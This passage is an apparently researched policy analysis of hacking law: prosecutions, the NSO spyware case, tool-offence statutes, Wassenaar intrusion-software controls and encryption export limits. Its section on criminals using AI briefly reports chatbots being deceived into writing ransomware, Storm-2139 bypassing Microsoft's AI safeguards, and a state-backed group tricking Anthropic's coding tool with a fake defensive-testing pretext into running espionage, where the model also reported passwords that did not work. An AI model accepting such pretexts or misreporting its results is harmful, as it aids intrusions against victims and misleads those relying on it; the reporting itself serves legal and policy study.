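Hackers are harder to prosecute when a government sponsors them than when it only tolerates them. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. TechTarget cites a UN estimate that stolen funds like these pay for about 40% of the country's weapons development. This gives the government a strong reason to protect the hackers, and the indictments against the group have led to no arrests.

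Many of the hackers police catch cannot pay for what they took or damaged. One of Mirai's creators, in his early twenties, received six months of home confinement, 2,500 hours of community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. A member of the Scattered Spider group received ten years in prison in August 2025 and an order to repay $13 million. Orders this large may show victims what the court thinks they are owed, but a young man leaving prison is unlikely to have millions of dollars. Shavell's explanation for imprisoning car thieves applies here too.

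Delay weakens punishment further. Israeli police arrested the two alleged operators of vDOS in September 2016, within hours of a journalist's report on the service, but their case was apparently still unresolved when Collier and colleagues published three years later. Requests for evidence from abroad can take so long that the data is gone before a foreign court approves them. Victims who have not kept adequate logs add to the problem. By contrast, the FBI's team for freezing stolen funds acts before a trial or even an arrest. In 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in about 3,900 reported frauds.

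In April 2026 two Americans, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, were each sentenced to four years in prison for using ransomware against US companies. Both had worked for cybersecurity firms, and Martin's employer, DigitalMint, helps victims deal with ransomware gangs. A programme that vetted users and gave trusted security professionals access to a powerful tool might well have admitted them.

### Charges without an arrest

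In May 2014 a federal grand jury indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking a steelworkers' union and American companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. The charges included economic espionage and conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. These were the first US criminal charges against known state employees for hacking of this kind, but none of the five has stood trial.

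An indictment like this can still have effects outside the courtroom. This one published the officers' names and photographs and enough evidence to make a denial less convincing, and it made it risky for them to travel to countries that cooperate with the United States. It also gave American diplomats a specific accusation to press. In September 2015, under the threat of sanctions, China's president Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

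The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had been falling since the middle of 2014. The timing fits the theory that public charges helped, but it also fits a reorganization of the Chinese armed forces and a campaign against corruption. The improvement may not have lasted, since American officials said by 2018 that China was breaking the agreement. Charges without an arrest therefore seem to work as a diplomatic tool rather than as ordinary punishment, and their value depends on what other pressure the government can apply.

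### A civil case against a spyware company

Conduct law is stronger against a company with an address, assets and a business to protect. NSO Group, an Israeli firm, sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. In 2019 it used WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 phones, whose owners included journalists, lawyers and human rights activists. WhatsApp sued NSO in California under the CFAA and a similar state law, and for breach of its terms of service.

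NSO first claimed the immunity that foreign governments have, because governments were its customers. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this claim in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In December 2024, the trial judge ruled that NSO had violated the two hacking laws and breached its contract with WhatsApp. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attack and about $167 million in punitive damages.

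In October 2025 the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensatory damages, because she considered the jury's ratio excessive. She also issued a permanent injunction that bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had argued that an injunction could put its whole business at risk, so the injunction may matter far more to the company than the $4 million. NSO appealed.

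The case succeeded against a firm that governments had hired, and the court did not have to ban spyware or decide who may own it. But the injunction came more than six years after the attacks and protects one messaging service, while the people whose phones NSO's customers searched received nothing from the judgment. WhatsApp also had the money and technical records for a long lawsuit. A journalist suing alone would have neither. (The US government had meanwhile put NSO on a trade blacklist, which is a capability control.)

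### Criminals who use AI

Police can catch offenders who use AI through the same mistakes that expose other offenders. In Japan, a 25-year-old man with no training in computing used several chatbots to write ransomware, hiding his purpose from them. Police discovered the program while investigating him for fraud. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted him and gave him a suspended three-year sentence. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had attacked anyone, because Japanese law makes it a crime to create a computer virus for use on other people's machines. The conviction is therefore a success for a law against making malicious tools, rather than for a law against intrusion alone.

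Ordinary hacking law was enough in another Japanese case. In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using stolen passwords to obtain mobile phone contracts, which they resold. The boys had used ChatGPT to improve the program they used to obtain the contracts. ChatGPT seems to have made a familiar fraud easier but caused prosecutors no difficulty, since they could charge the same acts whoever had written the code.

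Criminals may also steal access to the AI itself. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft-hosted AI services, bypassed their safeguards, and resold the access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024 under the CFAA and other laws, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities.

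Legal action reached the group's infrastructure and identified some of its members, but Microsoft did not announce any arrests. The case also shows how a law against misconduct can support a control on access. Microsoft's safeguards were meant to limit what customers could do, and the CFAA let it sue outsiders who broke in to get around them. Microsoft would have had no such claim against someone who made the same images by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

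Nobody faced public charges when Anthropic disclosed a more serious operation in November 2025. Two months earlier, the company had detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool to try to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators got the model to cooperate by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with humans stepping in at a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also made mistakes, such as when it reported finding passwords that didn't work.

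These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders have had little evidence to check them against. If the account is right, the CFAA poses no special difficulty, because people selected the targets and directed the campaign, though intrusions that no human ordered are a different matter. Prosecutors still face the old problem of reaching state-sponsored hackers in a country that will not hand them over. Anthropic could close the accounts it found without anyone being extradited. It did so, warned the affected organizations and shared evidence with the authorities within about ten days of starting its investigation.

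## What happens when the law targets hacking tools?

Police who cannot catch an attacker can sometimes catch the person who sold him the software, because a seller has to advertise and take payments, which makes him easier to find. A single seller may also have thousands of customers. Several countries therefore punish people who make, sell or obtain hacking tools, and many require a licence to export some of them. But security testers use much of the same software as intruders, so the effect of these laws depends on how they define the tools they cover.

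### Five descriptions of a forbidden tool

Congress passed an early law of this kind in 1968 to cover bugs and wiretaps. Section 2512 in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Anyone who makes, sells or possesses one for the interstate market can go to prison for up to five years if they knew, or had reason to know, what the design was good for, even if they never meant to listen to anybody. The section covers a microphone hidden in a wall socket but not an ordinary tape recorder. OpenJurist's *United States v. Herring* quotes an earlier appeals court decision, *Schweihs*, which said that Congress made a "careful and studied" decision to leave ordinary equipment alone, even if people could also use it covertly.

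The section treats advertising more strictly and forbids advertisements that promote any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception. A shop may sell a tape recorder, for example, but may not advertise it for secretly recording a spouse's conversations.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects the digital locks on films, music and software. Its section 1201, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans trafficking in a tool if it is designed primarily to get round a lock, if it has only limited commercial use apart from that, or if the seller knowingly markets it for that purpose. A tool designed primarily to get round a lock is therefore banned even if the seller never mentions copying.

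Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), known as the Budapest Convention, considers both a tool's design and a person's intent. A program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, and the person who makes, sells or possesses it must intend that someone use it to commit one. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated at length which tools to ban. They thought a ban on tools with only criminal uses would be almost impossible to enforce, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool had no lawful use. They also rejected a ban on all tools that depended on intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use devices. A separate paragraph protects tools for authorized testing.

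Countries can opt out of most of Article 6, and the United States did so in part, for tools that damage data or disrupt systems. (The newer United Nations convention has an article on "misuse of devices" too.)

Britain chose something close to the option the drafters had rejected. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to "any article", including any program or data. A person commits an offence by making or supplying an article intending it to be used for hacking, by obtaining one for that purpose, or by supplying one believing that criminal use is "likely". The maximum sentence is two years.

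Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain hacking offences. It punishes people who make, obtain or distribute such a program in preparation for one. A 2009 presentation on the Chaos Computer Club's conference site points out the oddity that German law punished preparing to spy on data but not attempting to do so.

| Law | Tools covered | State of mind | Protection for security testing |
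|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2512 | Devices primarily useful for secret interception | Knowledge of the design, or reason to know | None in general; exempts communications providers and government |
| DMCA section 1201 | Tools designed primarily to bypass copyright locks, with little other commercial use, or marketed for bypassing | Knowledge, for the marketing test | Narrow exemptions for encryption research and authorized testing |
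| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences | Intent that someone use the tool for an offence | Express exclusion |
| UK section 3A | Any article | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | None in the text; prosecutors have guidance |
| German section 202c | Programs whose purpose is a hacking offence | Preparing an offence, or accepting that one may follow | Authorized testing does not count as preparation |

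### The German ruling

The German wording caused alarm because nobody could be sure what a program's purpose was. In *Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Stuckenberg warned that people can commit these offences with harmless everyday programs, so a program's suitability for crime must not be enough to bring it under the law. The government agreed, but in explaining the bill it first wrote that a program would be covered if crime was *also* among its purposes, and later that dual-use tools fell outside the offence. The parliament's legal committee then said that only programs designed primarily for crime were covered. Schuster (2008) found the legislative materials contradictory.

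The government's own experts faced the same doubt. In September 2007 the magazine TecChannel reported Germany's federal information security office to the police for pointing the public to the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Prosecutors declined to pursue the complaint, but a small company had little reason to expect the same result.

Three complaints reached the constitutional court. One came from the director of a penetration-testing firm, which clients paid to attack their networks and report what it found. Some of the firm's software came from anonymous hacker forums and had probably been written for crime. Another complaint came from a computer science lecturer in Berlin who gave his students programs such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers on a network. Anyone could download the programs from his website. He warned students not to attack other people's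 machines, but he expected a few to do it anyway and had already heard of some who had.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the complaints in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). According to the law reporter's headnotes, the offence covers only programs that somebody developed or modified with the intention of using them for one of the listed crimes, and that intention must be objectively evident. A program's suitability for crime does not establish its purpose, even when it is especially suitable, so the offence does not cover dual-use tools such as nmap. A tester may also obtain real malware from a dubious forum if the owner of the computers has agreed to the test, because the tester is not preparing a crime.

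This reading was sensible, but it came almost two years after the law took effect, and security professionals had to learn from a court what the law meant. Even after the ruling, a draft recommendation in a Bundestag (2013) inquiry referred to uncertainty in security firms and universities, and called for a review of how the hacking offences affected the search for vulnerabilities.

### A penetration-testing framework

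Metasploit is a widely used framework for penetration testing. It contains a large library of working exploits and lets the user choose one, attach a program to run on the target, and launch the attack. The basic edition is free and open source. An intruder can use it in the same way as a hired tester.

Neither American law in the table seems to cover Metasploit. A tester can use it to switch on a microphone or record keystrokes, but its design does not make it primarily useful for secret interception, and it is not mainly a means of copying films. Under the Budapest Convention, a prosecutor would have trouble showing that its makers designed it primarily for crime, since testing is a large and lawful business. The German ruling should also protect Metasploit.

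British law is less certain because section 3A does not depend on what a tool was designed to do. When Parliament passed it in 2006, many in the security industry worried that it would cover their own research tools, as Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported. The offence of supplying an article depends on the word "likely", which the Act does not define. Suppose the German lecturer gives his program to 200 students, each with an independent 1% chance of using it for a crime. Nobody would call misuse of any particular copy likely, but the chance that at least one copy is misused is about 87%. The lecturer is therefore probably guilty if "likely" refers to the program in general, but not if it refers to each copy. Anyone who publishes a popular tool faces the same uncertainty, with far more users.

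The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, reduces the danger. It tells prosecutors to prove belief rather than suspicion, and to consider whether the supplier gave the tool to a vetted group of professionals or posted it openly. They should also ask whether the developer made it solely to commit crime, whether it is widely sold through legitimate channels, how many people have installed it, whether it has wide legitimate use, and how the criminal use compares with its original purpose. Metasploit does well on most of these questions.

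The question about commercial sale works poorly for free software, because some of the most respected security tools have never been for sale. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the original guidance generally acceptable but objected to this criterion, according to a news story reposted by the Computer Crime Research Center. A commenter on *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, called the test "mindbogglingly stupid". Guidance also does not narrow the offence itself, so it protects testers only as long as prosecutors follow it. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research has the same weakness.

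### A remote-access program

A remote-access program lets one person operate another's computer over the internet. Companies use such programs to repair their employees' laptops. A criminal version, usually called a remote-access trojan, does much the same thing without the owner's knowledge. Most of the criminal version's functions also have legitimate uses. A company installing a program on a thousand computers wants it to install silently, and some employers and parents want to record what happens on a screen.

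A program's design can still be strong evidence of its purpose when several functions suggest the same use. A program that hides itself from the owner, collects saved passwords and switches on the camera without warning is hard to explain as a repair tool. Section 2512 may then apply to its interception functions. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty in Virginia to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that secretly recorded calls and messages on another person's phone. The court fined him $500,000. His company's business plan had described its main market as people who suspected their partners of cheating.

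Sellers of a remote-access trojan may also learn a lot about their buyers. Imminent Monitor, which cost about $35, had more than 14,500 buyers before police shut it down in 2019. The Australian Federal Police found that 14.2% of the Australians who had paid for it through PayPal were named as respondents in domestic violence orders. But a court would need evidence that the seller knew something like this about his buyers when he sold the tool.

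### The case of NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Hot Springs, Arkansas, wrote a remote-access program called NanoCore and sold it for $25. It could record keystrokes, extract passwords and turn on a webcam without the owner's knowledge. Criminals used it to infect, or try to infect, more than 100,000 computers. Huddleston does not appear to have broken into any of them, and when he was arrested in 2017, the Daily Beast described him as a hacker who had hacked nobody. He said he wrote NanoCore for people who needed cheap remote administration, such as school technicians and parents.

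The CFAA has no general tool offence, so prosecutors accused Huddleston of helping his customers commit ordinary CFAA crimes. Under federal law, a person who knowingly and intentionally aids a crime is guilty of the crime itself. The government therefore did not have to prove that NanoCore was primarily a criminal tool, but it did have to prove what Huddleston knew and intended.

Huddleston advertised NanoCore on HackForums, the hacking forum that later closed its market in attack-for-hire services. This mattered a great deal because buyers there discussed intrusions openly. His other product, Net Seal, made his position worse. It was a licensing system that let software authors control who could run their programs, and Huddleston provided it to Zachary Shames, a student who sold a program for stealing keystrokes. Shames used Net Seal to distribute that program to about 3,000 people, who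 infected some 16,000 computers. Huddleston could more easily have claimed to have misjudged his customers if he had only written a remote-administration tool and had not also helped someone else sell spyware.

In Huddleston's favour, he had used Net Seal to cut off some customers he caught discussing hacking. This suggests he made some effort to prevent misuse, but it also proves that he knew misuse was happening and had the means to stop it. Developers can plead ignorance if they never monitor their customers, but monitoring may produce the evidence that convicts them. The law would be better if it gave developers real credit for cutting off criminals.

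In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He admitted distributing NanoCore to hundreds of people and knowing that some of them intended to use it maliciously. In February 2018 he received 33 months in prison, more than the two-year maximum for the British tool offence. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much a seller must know about his buyers, so the case is weaker authority than its fame suggests.

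Prosecutors have also used section 2512 against malware. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, pleaded guilty in 2019 to charges that included one under section 2512. The charges concerned Kronos, a program for stealing banking passwords that he had helped write when he was younger. The judge took his later work into account and sentenced him to time served. A licensing office might reasonably have refused Hutchins a license at 18 and granted him one at 23.

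### What copyright law adds

Copyright courts have spent longer than criminal courts on the liability of people who sell tools to wrongdoers. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers used it to copy their broadcasts. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods, and held that selling the recorder was lawful because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony surely knew that some customers would infringe, but this general knowledge did not make it liable.

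*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited the protection for distributors of products with substantial lawful uses. Grokster and StreamCast distributed free file-sharing programs, and the studios' evidence suggested that about 90% of the available files were copyrighted. The Court did not decide whether the remaining 10% was substantial. It held unanimously that a distributor who promotes infringement, through clear expression or other active steps, is liable. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, which courts had already found to encourage infringement. They had made no effort to filter copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew with use. The Court added that a failure to filter would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

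*Sony* and *Grokster* were civil copyright cases, so they do not decide when a programmer is guilty of hacking. But they draw a distinction that hacking law also needs, between knowing that some customers will misuse a product and seeking out customers who are likely to. The publisher of Metasploit resembles Sony, because it sells to a lawful market and knows in general that some users will misuse the tool. Huddleston was closer to Grokster, because he looked for customers on a forum full of people who broke into computers. The *Grokster* rule is useful for general-purpose tools because it depends on what the seller did, so courts can apply it without deciding what the tool is for.

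Sellers lose much of their protection when a legislature uses a test of design instead, as in section 1201 of the copyright act. The section expressly leaves the ordinary rules on contributory infringement unchanged, but those rules are no defence to a claim under the section itself. In 2004 a federal court in California stopped 321 Studios from selling a program that copied DVDs. The company argued that customers used it to back up films they owned. The court held that these lawful uses did not matter, because the program was primarily designed to get round the encryption on the discs. The company would have had a much better case under *Sony* alone.

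Section 1201's exemptions for researchers are also narrow. A person may distribute a tool for security testing only if its "sole purpose" is testing with the owner's permission. A general-purpose tool can hardly meet that condition, since someone can always use it without the owner's permission.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Criminal law does little about a spyware company that sells to governments, because the police who would enforce the law may be its customers. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found documents offering the surveillance program FinFisher to Egypt's security service, and researchers found similar European products on the computers of dissidents elsewhere. European governments looked for a way to stop the sales.

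Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, member states agree on a list of military and dual-use items and control exports of them under their own laws. In December 2013, the members adopted a British proposal to add a definition of "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program executes instructions from outside.

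The members controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the "technology", or know-how, for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, a traveller who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have been an exporter. In a spyware sale, the rules covered the police officer's control panel but not the hidden program on the target's phone.

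The arrangement also has a general exemption for software that is "generally available to the public", as the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* explains. The free edition of Metasploit was therefore not controlled, although a commercial product with much the same functions might be. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, because a licence cannot keep a freely available program from anyone. But it also lets a maker avoid the control by giving the tool to everybody, including the people the control was meant to stop.

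The US Commerce Department published its version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products that included or supported exploits for unknown flaws. In its explanation, the department said the rule would cover penetration-testing products. It received more than 260 comments in two months, most of them hostile. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

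An example shows why the researchers objected. A researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a program made by a company in Berlin. The company doubts that the flaw is serious, so she writes an exploit to prove that it is and wants to send an explanation of how the exploit works. The exploit defeats a protective measure and makes the program run outside instructions, so it fits the definition of intrusion software. Her explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, so she needs a licence to send it to Berlin, and the company remains vulnerable while she waits. She may need another licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague in her own office, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

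Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and several colleagues had criticized the definition itself in 2014, arguing that changing a program's execution path is a basic technique of security engineering. Antivirus programs do it to watch other software, and some updates do it to repair a program without restarting it. The definition described how spyware worked, but spyware differed from these programs because it was used without the device owner's consent.

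Some of the losses were real. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a mobile hacking contest in Tokyo because it was uncertain about Japan's version of the rules. Contestants there would have demonstrated new exploits so that manufacturers could fix the flaws. The wording of the rules was only part of the problem. The European Union had applied the same definition since the end of 2014 with much less protest, but the American proposal was harsher because it offered exporters almost none of the usual exceptions.

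### The repair

The Commerce Department abandoned its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other Wassenaar members. They agreed on changes in December 2017.

| Words of 2013 | Ordinary work they also described | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for the "operation" of, or "communication with", intrusion software | Defensive products that interact with malware in order to study or block it | "Command and control" replaced both phrases |
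| "Technology" for developing intrusion software | Reporting a flaw, or sharing an analysis of an attack | Exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| Software specially designed for delivering intrusion software | Systems that install updates | Exemption for tools limited to authorized updates |

The members kept the broad technical definition of intrusion software almost unchanged and exempted activities according to their purpose. Under the new text, the researcher in Ohio can send her exploit to Berlin because she is disclosing a vulnerability.

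The US issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It requires a licence for the listed items but makes an exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, for most sales to most countries. The exception does not cover many government buyers in countries that raise security or human rights concerns. It also does not apply when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer without its owner's permission.

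That last condition is close to the CFAA's idea of authorization. The rule began with a technical description of software but ended up depending on who the buyer was and what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans. It is better than the 2015 proposal, but it requires companies to make judgements that a small exporter may find difficult, and the penalties for getting them wrong are severe.

### Did spyware sales fall?

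No public figures show that the spyware market has shrunk since the controls of 2013. Sales are secret, and counts of companies mostly reflect how hard researchers have looked. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, listed 435 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware market in its first survey in 2024, and 561 a year later. The second count includes older companies that were left out of the first, so the increase does not prove that the market grew.

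A licensing requirement stops a sale only if the licensing government wants it to. Italy gave the spyware firm Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries in 2015, then withdrew it the following year after a hacker published the company's emails and journalists reported on its customers. Israel, home to several leading spyware firms, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but has adopted much of its list. Its defence ministry approved exports of NSO's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and political opponents. In both countries, the exporters were subject to controls, and officials used their discretion to approve the sales.

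Controls have worked better when a government was willing to enforce them. German prosecutors investigated the group behind FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, and seized its accounts. The group was insolvent by early 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers. Prosecutors had to show only that the company had exported the software without permission, not what Turkish officials had done with it. This is an advantage of a capability rule over a law against hacking, because prosecutors usually can't get evidence of what a foreign intelligence service did.

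### NSO and the Entity List

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List. The department said it did so because NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it to target officials, journalists, activists and others. American suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and in NSO's case the department's default is to refuse. The department also listed Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm, along with a Russian and a Singaporean company.

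The Commerce Department judged NSO's conduct and then restricted what the company could buy. This required no definition of intrusion software, so security researchers did not have to worry that the wording would cover their work. Unlike a ban, the listing still lets NSO sell Pegasus abroad, because it restricts the company's purchases from American suppliers rather than its exports.

NSO suffered anyway, probably more from its reputation than from the loss of American parts. Lenders worried about its debts, and in 2022 it dismissed about 100 employees and replaced its chief executive. The American defence contractor L3Harris considered buying its technology but gave up after the White House objected. Around the same time, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries where its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. That may have reduced the Israeli industry's sales more than the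 American measure did, but the two effects are hard to separate because American pressure probably encouraged the Israeli decision.

American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO in 2025. The company was still on the Entity List at the beginning of 2026 and was trying to get off it. The government can remove a company from the list without a court's approval, so a change in policy could end the sanction.

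Other sellers have adapted the way ransomware gangs did after police raids. The United States put companies in the Intellexa group, which sells the spyware Predator, on the Entity List in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on the group in 2024. Researchers at the security firm Recorded Future saw Predator activity decline after these measures and then return later in 2024 on new servers.

### Why purpose stops working as a test

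A court can infer a tool's purpose from its design, its marketing, or what most buyers do with it. For a microphone hidden in a wall socket, all three indicate the same purpose, so a test of purpose works well. Few honest buyers lose anything, and the seller cannot easily change the device to escape the law without making it useless to customers.

The design of a general-purpose hacking tool doesn't show whether it was made for crime. Metasploit has to be able to break into computers to be useful to, say, a hospital's security team. Its marketing and most of its known users are respectable. A legislature can keep the requirement that a tool be designed "primarily" for crime and so exempt Metasploit, as Germany in effect did, but criminals are then free to obtain it. Or it can drop the test of design and rely on what the supplier believed, as Britain did. But every supplier of a popular tool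 believes that somebody will misuse it, so this approach means either convicting all of them or relying on prosecutors to decide whom to charge.

A frontier AI model is even more general-purpose than these tools, since hacking is a small part of what people do with it. Even a model that finds vulnerabilities better than most professionals would not be "designed primarily" for crime. A more technical definition would not necessarily help, as the Wassenaar definition shows, because a precise description of how an attack works also describes how a defender tests for it.

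Tests of purpose can still apply to products that people build from general models. In 2023 a seller on HackForums advertised a chatbot called WormGPT for writing fraudulent emails and malicious code. He said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight language model. A court could infer WormGPT's purpose from his advertisements, much as prosecutors inferred Huddleston's intent from where he sold NanoCore. Those advertisements would not be evidence against the developers of GPT-J, and a buyer who knew how to run that model himself would not have needed WormGPT.

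## What did export controls on encryption and fast computers achieve?

When a legislature cannot define a general-purpose tool by its use, it can set a numerical limit instead. US export rules on encryption depended on the length of a program's key, and those on computers depended on how many operations a machine could perform per second. An official could check either number without knowing what the buyer intended. But both limits went out of date as computers improved, because faster machines could break longer keys and ordinary offices began to buy computers as fast as those once found only in weapons laboratories.

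### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method has to guess keys, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. The table is based on an assumed rate of 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built in 1998.

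| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

A government that limits exports to 40 bits is therefore allowing foreigners a lock that it expects to be able to open.

### From munition to ordinary export

Until late 1996 the State Department controlled encryption exports as munitions. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that the rules covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. Americans could buy stronger products at home, so Netscape offered its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for domestic customers and 40-bit keys for everyone else.

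In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with keys far beyond the export limit. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1993 federal prosecutors in California began investigating whether this counted as exporting a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The rules did not cover printed matter, so anyone could lawfully send the book abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild a later version of the program.

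The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the police could still unlock. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a given chip, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves. The chip sent a short block of data that identified it to investigators, with a 16-bit checksum meant to expose tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could get strong encryption that investigators could not unlock by trying random blocks until one passed the check. There were only 65,536 possible checksums, so this usually took less than an hour. Few people outside government bought the chip anyway, and foreign customers had particularly little reason to want a telephone that the US government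 could wiretap.

In late 1996 the administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and tried to get the same access by offering companies an incentive. For two years, a company could export products with keys of up to 56 bits if it submitted a plan to add "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The controls mainly covered encryption used to keep information secret. Programs that only checked a user's identity or prevented piracy faced lighter rules, according to the *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*.

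The government stopped requiring key recovery for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, and on 14 January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most private customers. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency then in charge, lists the remaining controls: a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The rules now depended less on how strong the encryption was and more on who was buying it.

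### Breaking the keys in public

While the government debated how strong exported encryption could be, researchers and hobbyists showed that the permitted keys gave little protection. They mostly did this by answering public challenges, in which someone published an encrypted message and invited people to decrypt it.

| Date | Key | Who broke it | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a researcher in France | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers |
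| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley | 3½ hours | About 250 workstations |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers organized by Rocke Verser | 96 days | Thousands of computers linked over the internet |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The EFF | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The EFF and volunteers | 22 hours | The same machine and almost 100,000 computers |

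Netscape estimated that Doligez had used about $10,000 worth of computing, more than it thought most messages were worth to a thief. Less than eighteen months later, Goldberg did the equivalent work on machines his university already owned. The EFF's machine took between four and five days to break an average 56-bit key. In three years of continuous use, it could have broken more than 200 keys at a little over $1,000 each, not counting electricity and staff.

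These results showed a basic problem with controlling encryption by strength. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, needed keys that it could break and others could not. It had far more computing power than a graduate student, but computers improved so quickly that a student could break the same keys some years later. A message can stay valuable for longer than that, and anyone who recorded a bank's 40-bit traffic in 1995 could easily have decrypted it in 1998.

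### What foreigners could buy elsewhere

How much the controls could achieve depended heavily on whether buyers could get similar products from other countries, which researchers tried to measure by counting foreign products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. The researchers judged the foreign products comparable in quality, on average, to American ones.

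Some foreign companies owed their business partly to the controls. A Commerce Department advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, described a German firm, Brokat, that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In four years Brokat grew from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Other foreign sellers warned on their websites that American products came with red tape and might be weak.

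The total of 805 overstates the supply of strong encryption, though. Hoffman and colleagues could identify only 167 products that used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard, about a fifth of the total, although they presented this as a minimum. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against encryption controls, paid for part of the work. The Commerce Department and the NSA had also warned in a 1996 study that some foreign products were less secure than advertised. But they added that customers could not tell the difference, so American companies might lose sales even to bad products.

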